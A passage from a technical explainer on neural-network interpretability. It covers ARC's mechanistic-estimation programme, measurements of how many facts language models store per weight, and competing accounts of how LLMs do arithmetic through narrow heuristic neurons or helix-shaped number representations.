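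1. G takes no more time, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times.
2. On average over random contexts, G has no more squared error than 1/ε² random samples would have: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
3. G is mechanistic.

The third condition has no formal definition. Roughly, G's estimate must not rely on unexamined inputs resembling the examined ones. Suppose the explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, and G then checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets an output of 1 on each. Its estimate should become 100/2ⁿ. A sampler would return 1, because it extrapolates from those 100 inputs to the rest without a reason to expect the same output.

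The context rules out a trivial solution in which π contains the average output and G copies it. With a context of 100 bits, π would have to contain 2¹⁰⁰ answers for G to copy, too many to fit in an explanation about as long as the weights. The principle requires accuracy only on average over contexts, because a particular context might contain a complicated program that π contains no information about.

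ARC lets π be as long as the weights for two reasons. Training could then update the explanation about as quickly as the network. ARC also thinks it would be an outrageous coincidence if an object contained much more structure than its length allows. Under the principle, an explanation can therefore count as "short" without being any shorter than the network, and G receives the weights as well as the explanation. So proving the principle would not show that trained networks have descriptions shorter than themselves. ARC also doesn't expect people to be able to read these explanations.

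A small example shows why an explanation might make up for the lack of samples. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but its output depends only on the first ten, and 49 percent of the 1,024 possible cases give 1. The explanation can be just a list of the bits that matter. In the time of 1,024 runs, G can check every case and get the exact answer, while 1,024 random samples have a typical error of 1.6 percentage points. In the time of 512 runs, G can check half the cases and assume that half of the rest give 1. Its typical error is then 1.1 points, compared with 2.2 for sampling. The advantage is modest because the unchecked cases have no structure to exploit, which is why ARC conjectures only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling in general. ARC expects them to do much better for highly structured networks.

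Even if the principle is true and a good explanation exists, there may be no feasible way to find it. A second version therefore adds an algorithm that builds π from the training run as it happens, in time at most proportional to the training time. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn more from its code than from its outputs. ARC thinks that analysing a network's finished weights would be hopeless if they were scrambled like this, so the algorithm uses the training run instead.

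### Networks with random weights

The principle is easiest to test on untrained networks, where π can be empty because training has added no structure. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of layers, with n neurons in each layer. The weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, and the inputs from a standard normal distribution. The task is to estimate the average value of each output over these inputs, given the network's weights.

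The method extends the calculation with means and covariances from the previous section. Means and covariances are the first two orders of a series of statistics called cumulants. The higher orders are zero for a bell curve and measure how a distribution departs from one. The algorithm starts from the known cumulants of the inputs and carries them through the network, up to a chosen order K. A simple formula gives the exact cumulants after multiplication by a weight matrix. At each ReLU layer, the algorithm expands the ReLU function into polynomials and keeps only the most important terms. The estimate is the first cumulant of the output, which is its mean.

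The difficult part is deciding which terms to drop. In a wide network, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so terms with high powers of it are tiny. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Dropping the same terms when a neuron is repeated leaves a large error, so Wu and colleagues handle those cases separately. With this correction and one other, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Without them, it doesn't fall with width.

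For networks of fixed depth, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU and a squared error no larger than about 1/n². It also gives no guarantee for any particular width, so Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. For the same number of operations, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, these versions began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4.

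The method is especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. In one test, Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value near the end of the network exceeds 3. The method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples, and its relative error was under 30 percent for probabilities around 1 in 570,000. That many samples would almost certainly contain no such event, so sampling would estimate the probability as zero.

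A network with four hidden layers of this width has 327,680 weights, about 760 times as many as the AlgZoo network that ARC can't explain. This is little evidence of how hard it would be to explain a trained network of the same size. By surprise accounting, a random network has undergone no optimization, and its average output is unsurprising to begin with. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* points out that training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm drops those. Wu and colleagues used their estimates in place of samples to train a small network to imitate a random one. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the small network's weights were no longer random.

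### Random products and a public contest

ARC has also tried the principle on problems without neural networks. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers averages of products of many random factors, such as the share of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. In that example, each clause contributes a factor of 1 if the assignment satisfies it and 0 if not, so the product is 1 only when every clause holds. The method multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step, keeping the parts most likely to affect the final average, given the kind of factors still to come. This roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors, for random formulas and for the volume where random half-spaces overlap. It does worse for the permanents of random matrices of zeros and ones.

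Depth remains a problem for the neural-network method. In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a public competition to find better algorithms for random networks. According to AIcrowd, the first task used networks with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and allowed about 34 billion operations per network, enough to run it on about 32,000 random inputs. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, and competed for $100,000 in prizes. The next phase used 32 layers. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the methods, lists passing moments or cumulants through the layers as no longer competitive, but at least one entry in September was still built on ARC's third-order method. AIcrowd scheduled the results for 1 October 2026.

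### Finding the explanation during training

ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the explanation after each training step, so that the estimator has a record of which high-order cumulants have become important. One idea is for the explanation to describe a structured random process from which the trained weights look like a typical draw. That would make the explanation a compressed form of the weights and restore the link between understanding and short descriptions. ARC doubts that the idea works in its simplest form. If a network begins by computing a function of its weights that is hard to invert, the estimator may need a compressed form of that function's output rather than of the weights.

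Progress on this step has been slow. In 2025, ARC reported a partial solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer. In a 2026 overview of the research, an ARC researcher wrote that they didn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use structure.

Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director, describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, so that gradient descent could find both. He gives the second bet less than even odds. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete at about 10 percent. If the approach fails, he thinks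 there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, puts the chance of success near zero. One of his objections is that some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. For example, GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. A search for explanations has to accept such regularities as given, but if it accepts too many, it might also accept without explanation that a model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, which is what ARC wants to explain.

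He also doubts that the search would use its limited computation well. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but nothing that connects the two. An objective that rewards deeper explanations could lead the search to Newton's theory of gravity, although the theory plays no part in the network's behaviour. Another difficulty is that a model's success may depend on things outside it, such as a Python interpreter, the internet or other people.

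ARC has since given more definite answers. It now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone and to take only facts about the data as given, preferably simple ones. Christiano expects a good explanation of a chess program to predict its win rate against a given opponent using less computation than playing the games would take. ARC is willing to learn facts about the data from samples because training may have shaped a model to fool people, while nothing has shaped the data to do so. It would also use data to learn facts about outside tools, such as the reliability of a calculator.

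ARC also no longer plans to choose which behaviours to explain. A single explanation, built during training, would cover all the structure the network has learned, and the estimator would handle unstructured details by using more computation. This avoids rediscovering gravity, but it requires an account of the whole network. AlgZoo tests whether ARC can give such an account without the complications of real data, and even there the largest network ARC has succeeded in explaining has 32 parameters. Matolcsi wrote that he would be extremely impressed if one method could explain several networks that do different algorithmic tasks. AlgZoo covers four kinds of task, but ARC's three case studies all concern the second-largest number.

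## Must an explanation restate everything the network knows?

In AlgZoo's tasks, the right answer follows from the input. A language model also has to complete sentences like "The Colosseum is in the country of", where the answer depends on a fact about the world. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France doesn't help to work out where the Colosseum is, so a model has to store the two facts separately. A list of unrelated facts has no description much shorter than the list itself. If a network stores millions of them, a complete description of the network has to include them all, however simple the rest of the network is.

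### Simple rules and a complicated world

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that trained networks may have no compact description. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and people who work with such code understand it well. But after training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it recognises a cat except by pointing to those weights.

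Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difference to the complexity of the world. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a similarly short method for judging a Go position, and any small set of rules leaves out much of what a strong player needs. Everyday knowledge is also hard to shorten. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, but no general principle implies either fact.

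Lillicrap and Kording cite attempts to compress image classifiers, which could not easily get below about 100,000 parameters. At 32 bits each, that is 3.2 million bits, about 100 times the size of a 100-line program with 40 characters per line. These results show only what engineers had achieved by 2019, and Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may yet find a compact description. They suggest that a useful one would let people write code that builds a powerful network without any learning. Until then, they recommend studying the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, which fit into a few equations.

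### The training recipe as an explanation

The training recipe described earlier (the code, data and random seed) is short only if we don't count the data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) mention a model with 8 billion weights, which take up about 32 gigabytes, trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes. With the data included, the recipe is more than 200 times as long as the weights. The true ratio is probably larger, since 7 terabytes allows less than 4 bits per token, too few for uncompressed text.

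The recipe is useful because an engineer who knows the learning rule can change it to train a better network or one for another task. Someone who has only the finished weights can do little except run them.

But the training recipe doesn't show how the network computes its answers. For example, about a third of Yip and colleagues' modular addition networks didn't closely match the basic mechanism, and nobody could have identified them from the recipe without training the networks and looking inside.

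The recipe can still help explain why a network gives a certain answer. A model completes "The Colosseum is in the country of" with "Italy" because its training text placed the Colosseum in Italy. Influence functions can make such explanations more precise by estimating how much each training example contributed to an output. These explanations do not explain how the model finds "Italy" among everything else it has stored.

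### How many facts fit into a weight?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much language models store by training them on invented facts. They generated up to 20 million fictional people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and pronoun. These choices amount to 47.6 bits per person. For 10 million people, the names add log₂(160/10) = 4 bits per person, because the network has to learn which of 160 million possible names occur. The whole population therefore takes about 516 million bits.

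This count works only if the facts are random. A designer could build any fixed set of facts into the architecture, and the network could then reproduce them all with no trainable weights. But no single architecture, chosen in advance, can do this for every possible set of random facts.

Allen-Zhu and Li measure how much a network has learned about a person by starting with the 47.6 bits in the person's details and subtracting the surprise that remains when the network predicts them. If the network gives the correct details a combined probability of 1/8, 3 bits of surprise remain, so it has learned 44.6 bits. They add up the bits learned about all the people and divide by the number of weights to get the network's capacity in bits per weight.

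They tested networks with 1 million to 500 million weights. When training presented each fact 1,000 times in varied wording, the best networks stored at least 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. The networks could also use the facts to answer questions, so they had not merely memorised sentences. When useless text made up seven eighths of the training tokens, networks that saw each useful fact 100 times stored about a twentieth as much. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced this loss to about a factor of two.

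Morris and colleagues used random strings instead of biographies. Each string has 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no general pattern can help to predict it. They trained networks on more and more strings and calculated how many bits each network saved in encoding them. The savings rose with the number of strings and then levelled off at the network's capacity. A network with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes. (One caption in the paper gives 23.9 megabytes for this network, presumably a mistake for megabits.)

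*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test with its own transformers and found a much lower capacity, so no single number of bits per weight holds for all networks. The table compares the measurements.

| Experiment | Bits per weight |
|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| The same, after rounding weights to 8 bits | 2 |
| The same, after rounding weights to 4 bits | 0.7 |
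| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact seen 100 times | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit weights | 3.5 |
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit weights | 3.8 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 |

Estimates for real facts vary even more. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that 7 billion weights could hold more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about 1 trillion weights to memorise Wikidata, a public database of facts, in 100 passes over it.

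### Two gigabytes of facts

At 2 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can store 2 gigabytes of facts, while the weights themselves take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A description that included every stored fact could therefore be much shorter than the weights, but it would be too long for anyone to read. Two gigabytes can hold the details of about 336 million of the fictional people, and someone who read one person's details every second would need more than ten years to finish.

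These figures are capacities, and a particular language model may have stored less. But no model that holds billions of bits of unrelated facts can be described in a few hundred bits, the length given by the formula based on the local learning coefficient for the largest Pythia model. With its weights rounded to 4 bits each, that model takes 27.6 billion bits. If Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 0.7 bits per weight applies to it, facts could account for at most about 4.8 billion of those bits, and the rest would be skills, noise or wasted space.

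### Athletes and their sports

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain how a network looks up a fact. They studied Pythia 2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion weights, using the names of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Given a prompt such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model has to answer "basketball".

They explained the overall route from name to answer:

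1. The first two attention layers bring "Michael" and "Jordan" together at the position of the last name.
2. Five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons in total, turn the combined name into activations that contain the athlete's sport. A weighted sum of these activations is enough to read it off.
3. Attention heads in later layers copy the sport to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer.

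Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied the last step in more detail. They found that several independent mechanisms contribute to the scores of possible answers, and that the correct answer gets the highest score because these contributions add up. Some attention heads retrieve an athlete's sport even when the prompt asks about something else.

Nanda and colleagues could not explain how the five MLP layers work. Their simplest hypothesis was that single neurons detect a first and last name together and then directly add the right sport. But the neurons that affected the sport most directly already depended on combinations of names detected by earlier neurons. A second hypothesis was that the first few layers scramble each name into an arbitrary code, which later layers look up. If so, activations in the scrambling layers should not help predict the sport of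 an athlete whose name wasn't used to fit the weighted sum. But predictions for such athletes improved steadily through those layers. The researchers gave up after six or seven months of full-time work, though they don't rule out that another approach could succeed.

In a later post in the series, the team at Google DeepMind argues that the failure is unsurprising. An image classifier can detect edges on the way to recognising a cat, because many images share edges and edges help to identify objects. In pure memorisation, the names share no property that reveals the athlete's sport. If they did, the network could use it to guess the sports of athletes it had never seen. The intermediate neurons therefore have no general meaning to discover. We can always describe a neuron by listing its value for each athlete, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, but this only replaces one lookup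 table with thousands of others.

Nanda and colleagues suggest treating these layers as a lookup table and studying how the rest of the network uses the results. The table is short for this task. If the three sports are equally common, recording the sports of 1,500 athletes takes 1,500 × log₂ 3 ≈ 2,377 bits, not counting the names. But we would need another table for every other kind of fact the model stores in the same layers.

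### Describing the mechanism, given the facts

We can explain how to use a dictionary without reciting its entries. The words are in alphabetical order, so a reader can open the book in the middle, see which half contains the word, and repeat with that half. With 100,000 entries, this takes about 17 steps. The explanation is the same length for a dictionary ten times as large, or one in another language with an alphabet.

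The corresponding measure for a network is conditional description length, the number of bits needed to describe the network to someone who already has the facts. If K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y, then

K(network) ≤ K(facts) + K(network | facts),

apart from a few bits for joining the two programs. The first term may be 16 billion bits. A researcher who wants to know how the network works needs only the second, which could be much smaller. The second term still includes any noise in the weights unless the target is what the network does instead of its exact weights.

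This measure is easy to abuse because the result depends on what we assume the reader already has. Nothing remains to describe if the reader has the weights, and if they have only the training data, the shortest description may be the training recipe. A reasonable restriction is to allow only facts that people could state without looking at the network, such as "Tim Duncan, sport, basketball". The description of the mechanism should also remain correct when we replace those facts with others, just as the instructions for using a dictionary don't depend on its definitions.

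Recent work has built networks that meet this requirement. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives a formula that calculates an MLP's weights directly from a list of facts. Each fact has a key k, a list of numbers that represents the question, and a value v that represents the answer. For an input x, the MLP computes a compressed approximation of

Σᵢ (kᵢ · x)² vᵢ,

where kᵢ · x measures how closely the input matches the key of fact i. If x is exactly one of the keys and all keys have length 1, that fact's value has a weight of 1. A random key in 768 dimensions typically overlaps with x by 0.036, so squaring reduces the weight of its value to about 0.0013. The other values mostly cancel, and the network picks the answer closest to the sum.

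The formula is one line long, however many facts the MLP stores. With W weights, it can store a number of facts proportional to W / log W. No method can beat this by more than a constant factor, because picking one of F answers takes log₂ F bits, so storing F facts with F possible answers takes F log₂ F bits.

*Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing a transformer's MLP with one that stores new facts, after which the transformer gives the new answers without retraining. In related experiments in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), transformers achieved over 99 percent accuracy on a measure designed to check that they take the facts from the MLP instead of memorising them in their attention weights. The rest of the network therefore had a way of using facts that didn't depend on which facts they were.

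For storing facts, this comes close to what Lillicrap and Kording asked for, a way to build a working network without learning. It also shows that a memory can have a short explanation even if none of its neurons has a general meaning. But these experiments used an artificial task, and the researchers had to simplify the transformer, for example by removing the connections that let information bypass a layer.

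Ordinary language models may not keep facts and mechanism so separate. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks without MLP layers still stored about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 presentations of each fact, so attention layers can hold facts too. Trained MLPs also store facts more efficiently than MLPs constructed with the formula, which come within a factor of 6 to 10 of trained ones, according to Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026). The formula may therefore explain how networks store facts, but nobody has shown that Pythia stores athletes' sports this way.

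### When is a skill a collection of facts?

Many tasks need both rules and memorised exceptions. To form English plurals, a network can usually add "s", but it has to memorise "children". If 200 of 10,000 nouns are exceptions, recording which ones takes about 1,400 bits, and the irregular plurals themselves take more. Facts can also be related. If two yes-or-no facts about each person agree 95 percent of the time, storing both takes about 1.29 bits per person instead of 2. Even the athletes aren't pure memorisation, since their last names alone allow better guesses than chance.

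The same network can also store a task either as a table of answers or as a method for calculating them. A table for addition modulo 59 has 59² = 3,481 entries and takes about 20,500 bits. Networks that learn such tasks often memorise the training examples first and only later switch to a general method, a change known as grokking. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the network's description length typically falls during this switch. If we gave the reader the table of sums as "facts", the conditional description would miss the change from memorising to calculating.

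Morris and colleagues propose a way to measure the boundary between memorisation and general knowledge. They compare the network with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the kind of text being tested. The amount memorised is the number of bits by which the network shortens a passage's description when the reference model is already available. If a passage takes 200 bits to describe with the reference model alone and 150 with both, the network has memorised 50 bits of it. Networks trained on ordinary text memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then began to rely more on general patterns.

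However, this measure separates what is peculiar to one training set from what many texts have in common, rather than facts from skills. A good reference model also encodes the fact that Paris is the capital of France, so that fact counts as general knowledge, as grammar does.

Go is harder to classify. A program that plays well might rely on thousands of patterns, each useful in a few positions. If we assumed the reader already knew those patterns, the remaining description would be short, but it would leave out most of what makes the program good at Go. A conditional description is only informative if the assumed facts don't include the skill we want to explain.

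### When a lookup table is enough

Surprise accounting doesn't require us to decide in advance what counts as a fact. Under this criterion, ARC accepts a lookup table if no other explanation has lower total surprise.

Suppose we want to explain why the network gives the correct sport for all 1,500 athletes. Without an explanation, each correct answer has a probability of one third, so the total surprise is 2,377 bits. A lookup table removes all the surprise but takes 2,377 bits to state, so the total stays the same. Now suppose a rule about names takes 100 bits to state and guesses the sport correctly 60 percent of the time. If it gives its guess a probability of 60 percent and each of the other two sports 20 percent, the remaining surprise averages about 1.37 bits per athlete. The total is then about 2,156 bits, so the best explanation is a rough rule with a table of corrections.

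General methods do better in this comparison where they exist, since a formula for modular addition can be much shorter than 20,500 bits. But a search that ends with a lookup table may have missed a better explanation. Six months of failed attempts on Pythia's MLP layers don't show that those layers have no further structure.

A table also covers only the inputs it lists, so it doesn't predict which sport Pythia will give for a misspelled name or for an athlete who isn't in its training text. A formula like the one for constructed MLPs does predict this, because an unfamiliar name still overlaps more with some stored keys than with others. If such a formula turned out to fit a trained network, it would need the table's list of facts plus only a few more bits, and it would also explain the network's mistakes.

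## Is a large collection of narrow rules an explanation?

Unlike unrelated facts, sums all follow from one short method, so a network that adds could have a short explanation. But researchers who looked inside language models found thousands of neurons that each seem to follow a narrow rule, such as raising the score of answers between 150 and 180. They call this kind of solution a bag of heuristics. They did not find a table of sums or a single obvious method. Each rule is easy to state, but the list is long, and it may have an undiscovered pattern that would make it shorter.

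### Finding the neurons that do arithmetic

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four language models: two versions of Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion weights, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The models answered problems such as "226 − 68 =", using numbers from 0 to 300 and the four basic operations. Each number is a single token, so a model has to produce the whole answer in one step. The smaller Llama 3 got 97 percent of additions and 84 percent of multiplications right.

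To find out which parts of the network matter, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on "226 − 68 =" but replaced one component's output with its output on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If this made 158 less likely or 38 more likely, the component mattered. In the smaller Llama 3, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. When the researchers fixed every component outside this circuit at its average activation, the model kept 96 percent of its performance, measured by the score of the correct answer.

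Few of the neurons in these MLP layers are necessary. The 200 most important in each of 16 layers, about 1.5 percent, were enough to solve the problems. That makes 3,200 neurons for each operation, with considerable overlap between operations. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each neuron was active and identified several types of rule:

- A number or the result lies in a certain range, such as 150 to 180.
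- A number or the result leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 after division by 5.
- A number or the result has certain digits, such as a 5 in the tens place.
- The two numbers are equal.
- In division, the result is one of a few unrelated numbers, such as 4, 5 or 7.

They then matched neurons to rules automatically. For a rule that applies to k problems, they listed the k problems on which the neuron was most active. For rules about the result, they also took into account how strongly the neuron's output weights favour the right answer. They counted a neuron as matching a rule if the two sets of problems overlapped by at least 60 percent, and 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one rule.

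This is a low threshold for broad rules. The rule "the first number is even" applies to half of all problems, so a neuron unrelated to it would already overlap by about 50 percent.

### How weak preferences add up to an answer

One neuron in layer 24 of the smaller Llama 3 is active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of those answers. For 226 − 68, this favours 158, but it also favours 30 wrong answers. Suppose, for illustration, that three other rules apply as well:

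| Answer | From 150 to 180 | 5 in the tens place | Even | Remainder 3 after division by 5 | Rules satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| 153 | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| 156 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| 178 | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| 258 | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |

Among the numbers from 0 to 999, only 158 satisfies all four rules. If each rule adds 1 to the score of every answer that satisfies it, 158 gets a probability of only 1.7 percent, because 16 other numbers satisfy three rules and 148 satisfy two. If each rule adds 5, perhaps because several neurons follow it, the probability rises to about 90 percent.

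None of these neurons needs the exact result of 226 − 68. A rough estimate places it between 150 and 180, and the last digits of the two numbers show that it is even.

### Removing the rules

Nikankin and colleagues tested each rule by switching off all the neurons that followed it. They used 100 problems to which the rule applied and 100 to which it did not, all of which the model had previously solved. For most rules, accuracy fell further on the problems to which the rule applied. The average drop was 29 percentage points, from 95 percent. In the example above, removing the rule about even numbers would leave 158 tied with 153, but a real network has other rules that can still separate them.

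For each problem, the researchers then removed neurons chosen from all the rules that applied to it. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules did apply reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The result held at every stage of training they examined, starting with the earliest at which the model was good at arithmetic. They found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

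These experiments show that the neurons matter, but each experiment either keeps a neuron's real activations or removes them, so none measures how accurate the network would be if every neuron followed its stated rule exactly. Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 problems the model solved with 50 it got wrong. On average, the problems it got wrong had more neurons whose rules applied, but those neurons raised the right answer's score slightly less. To predict the model's mistakes, we would therefore need to know how strongly each neuron acts on each problem, which a short label leaves out.

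### Othello

Nikankin and colleagues compare their findings with work on Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million weights that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal. Researchers found neurons that each detect a group of these patterns for one square, and in three of the network's layers these neurons accurately detect 75 percent of all the patterns. Removing one such neuron from the middle layers lowers the probability of the corresponding move by only about 1.5 percentage points on average.

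Other neurons help to keep track of the board. One responds when a player has just moved to A4 and B4 and C4 already hold discs. It shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's disc". This rule is sometimes wrong, in which case later layers correct it. The neuron doesn't respond to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

A short loop can generate all the legal-move patterns. For each of the 64 squares, it goes through the eight directions and every number of trapped discs that fits on the board, which gives 1,036 patterns. Listing them separately would take about 12 bits each, or about 12,400 bits in total, while the loop takes perhaps a few hundred.

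A transformer can't run such a loop over the board, because it reuses its weights for every move in the sequence but not for every square. It has to detect the same pattern separately in each place. We can therefore have a long list of neurons and a short description of what they do, though we would still have to record which neuron detects which patterns. The researchers thought Othello-GPT was most likely using a bag of heuristics, but could not rule out that it also contains a short algorithm.

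### Numbers as clock hands

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more compact method in two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and in Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the activations for a number a between 0 and 99 are approximately

C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where C is a matrix that turns these nine numbers into a full list of activations. The first entry grows steadily with a, while the others go round in circles, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a helix.

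Each circle works like a clock with T hours, and adding b moves the hand forward by b hours. For 36 + 59, the hand of the ten-hour clock moves forward 9 hours, from 6 to 5 (59 leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 10). The hand of the hundred-hour clock moves from 36 to 95. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices for a and b to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into the answer.

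To test this, the researchers replaced the real activations for *a* with the fitted helix. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 6.13 for a standard method that also keeps nine dimensions. The helix did worse on some other tasks. For multiplication by 1.5, it raised the score by 5.16, less than the standard method did, while the real activations raised it by 7.86. The activations therefore probably contain other structure as well.

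Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that layers 14 to 18 combine the two helices using a trigonometric identity such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate it in the network. They also say that the clock method may be one of several the models use, and their evidence for it was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Do the findings conflict?

Many of the narrow rules could describe how individual neurons respond to the helix. A cosine with period 2 is high for even numbers and low for odd ones, so a neuron that responds to it will appear to follow a rule about even numbers. Similarly, period 5 gives rules about remainders after division by 5, period 10 gives rules about last digits, and period 100 together with the steady first entry gives rules about broad ranges. On this view, each rule describes what a neuron does with numbers that reach it in the form of a helix.

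None of the four periods can single out multiples of 8, but Nikankin and colleagues show a subtraction neuron in Llama 3 that matches the rule "the result is a multiple of 8". They regard periodic features as part of a more complex mechanism. The two studies also used different problems. GPT-J solved 23 percent of Nikankin and colleagues' additions, which used numbers up to 300, but 80.5 percent of Kantamneni and Tegmark's, which used numbers up to 99 and came with instructions in the prompt.

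The main disagreement is about whether the neurons carry out one method together or contribute to the answer separately. The clock account is least complete on this question, because nobody has found the step that combines the two helices.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found a different kind of order among the neurons of Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Separate groups of neurons handle the units, tens and hundreds. When the researchers ran "347 + 231 =" but gave the units group its activations from "261 + 512 =", the answer changed from 578 to 573. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, such replacements produced exactly the intended change in 51 percent of additions for units, 33 percent for tens and 68.5 percent for hundreds. The rates were lower in the larger Llama 3, between 15 and 33.5 percent. The digit groups don't seem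 to handle carrying, because when the new units digits added up to more than 9, the units digit of the answer usually changed but the tens digit didn't go up by 1.

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the narrow rules may be fragments of these digit groups. A neuron for results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 may be sensitive to the units digit, and one for results between 200 and 290 may be sensitive to the hundreds digit. They examined the most discriminating neurons in each group and found that the rules usually matched the group's digit. For instance, a neuron for even results belonged to the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. They describe this analysis as preliminary.

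*Circuit Tracing* replaces a model's MLP layers with a more interpretable approximation and follows individual steps through it. Researchers used it to study addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. For 36 + 59, one path estimates a sum near 92, while another uses a stored rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Only one number from 88 to 97 ends in 5, so together the two paths give 95.

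The rule for 6 and 9 also applies outside ordinary sums. It helps the model predict a journal article's publication year from the volume number, because the model has to add the volume number to a year. When researchers replaced it with the rule for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The rule for 6 and 9 covers few pairs of digits but applies in many kinds of text, so it explains more than one would expect from its label. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the neurons studied by Nikankin and colleagues also apply across different forms, comparing problems written in symbols, words and code. If each form used different neurons, a full list of rules would have to be longer.

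### The cost of a list of rules

Each MLP neuron in the smaller Llama 3 has three lists of 4,096 weights, which take 196,608 bits at 16 bits per weight. A label for its rule might take 40 bits, with about 18 to identify the neuron, 14 for the rule and 8 for its strength. This label length is only illustrative. The table uses these figures to compare descriptions of the 3,200 addition neurons. Only the last description includes the rest of the network.

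| Description | Approximate bits |
|---|---|
| All the neurons' weights | 629 million |
| A 40-bit label for every neuron | 128,000 |
| Labels for 91 percent, full weights for the others | 57 million |
| "Add the two numbers", with a list of the model's errors | 45,000 |

The labels take about 1/5,000 as many bits as the weights, so even a large collection of rules compresses the network considerably. But this assumes that every neuron has a label and that the labels preserve what matters. If we write out the weights of the 9 percent of neurons without a rule, the description is only 11 times shorter than the full list of weights.

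The last row describes only the input-output function, as do the sentence and list of exceptions for the largest-number network. There are 301 × 301 = 90,601 possible additions, and the model gets about 3 percent of them wrong. Recording which additions it gets wrong takes about 17,600 bits, and recording each wrong answer takes up to 10 more. This description is shorter than the list of labels, but it leaves out how the model adds.

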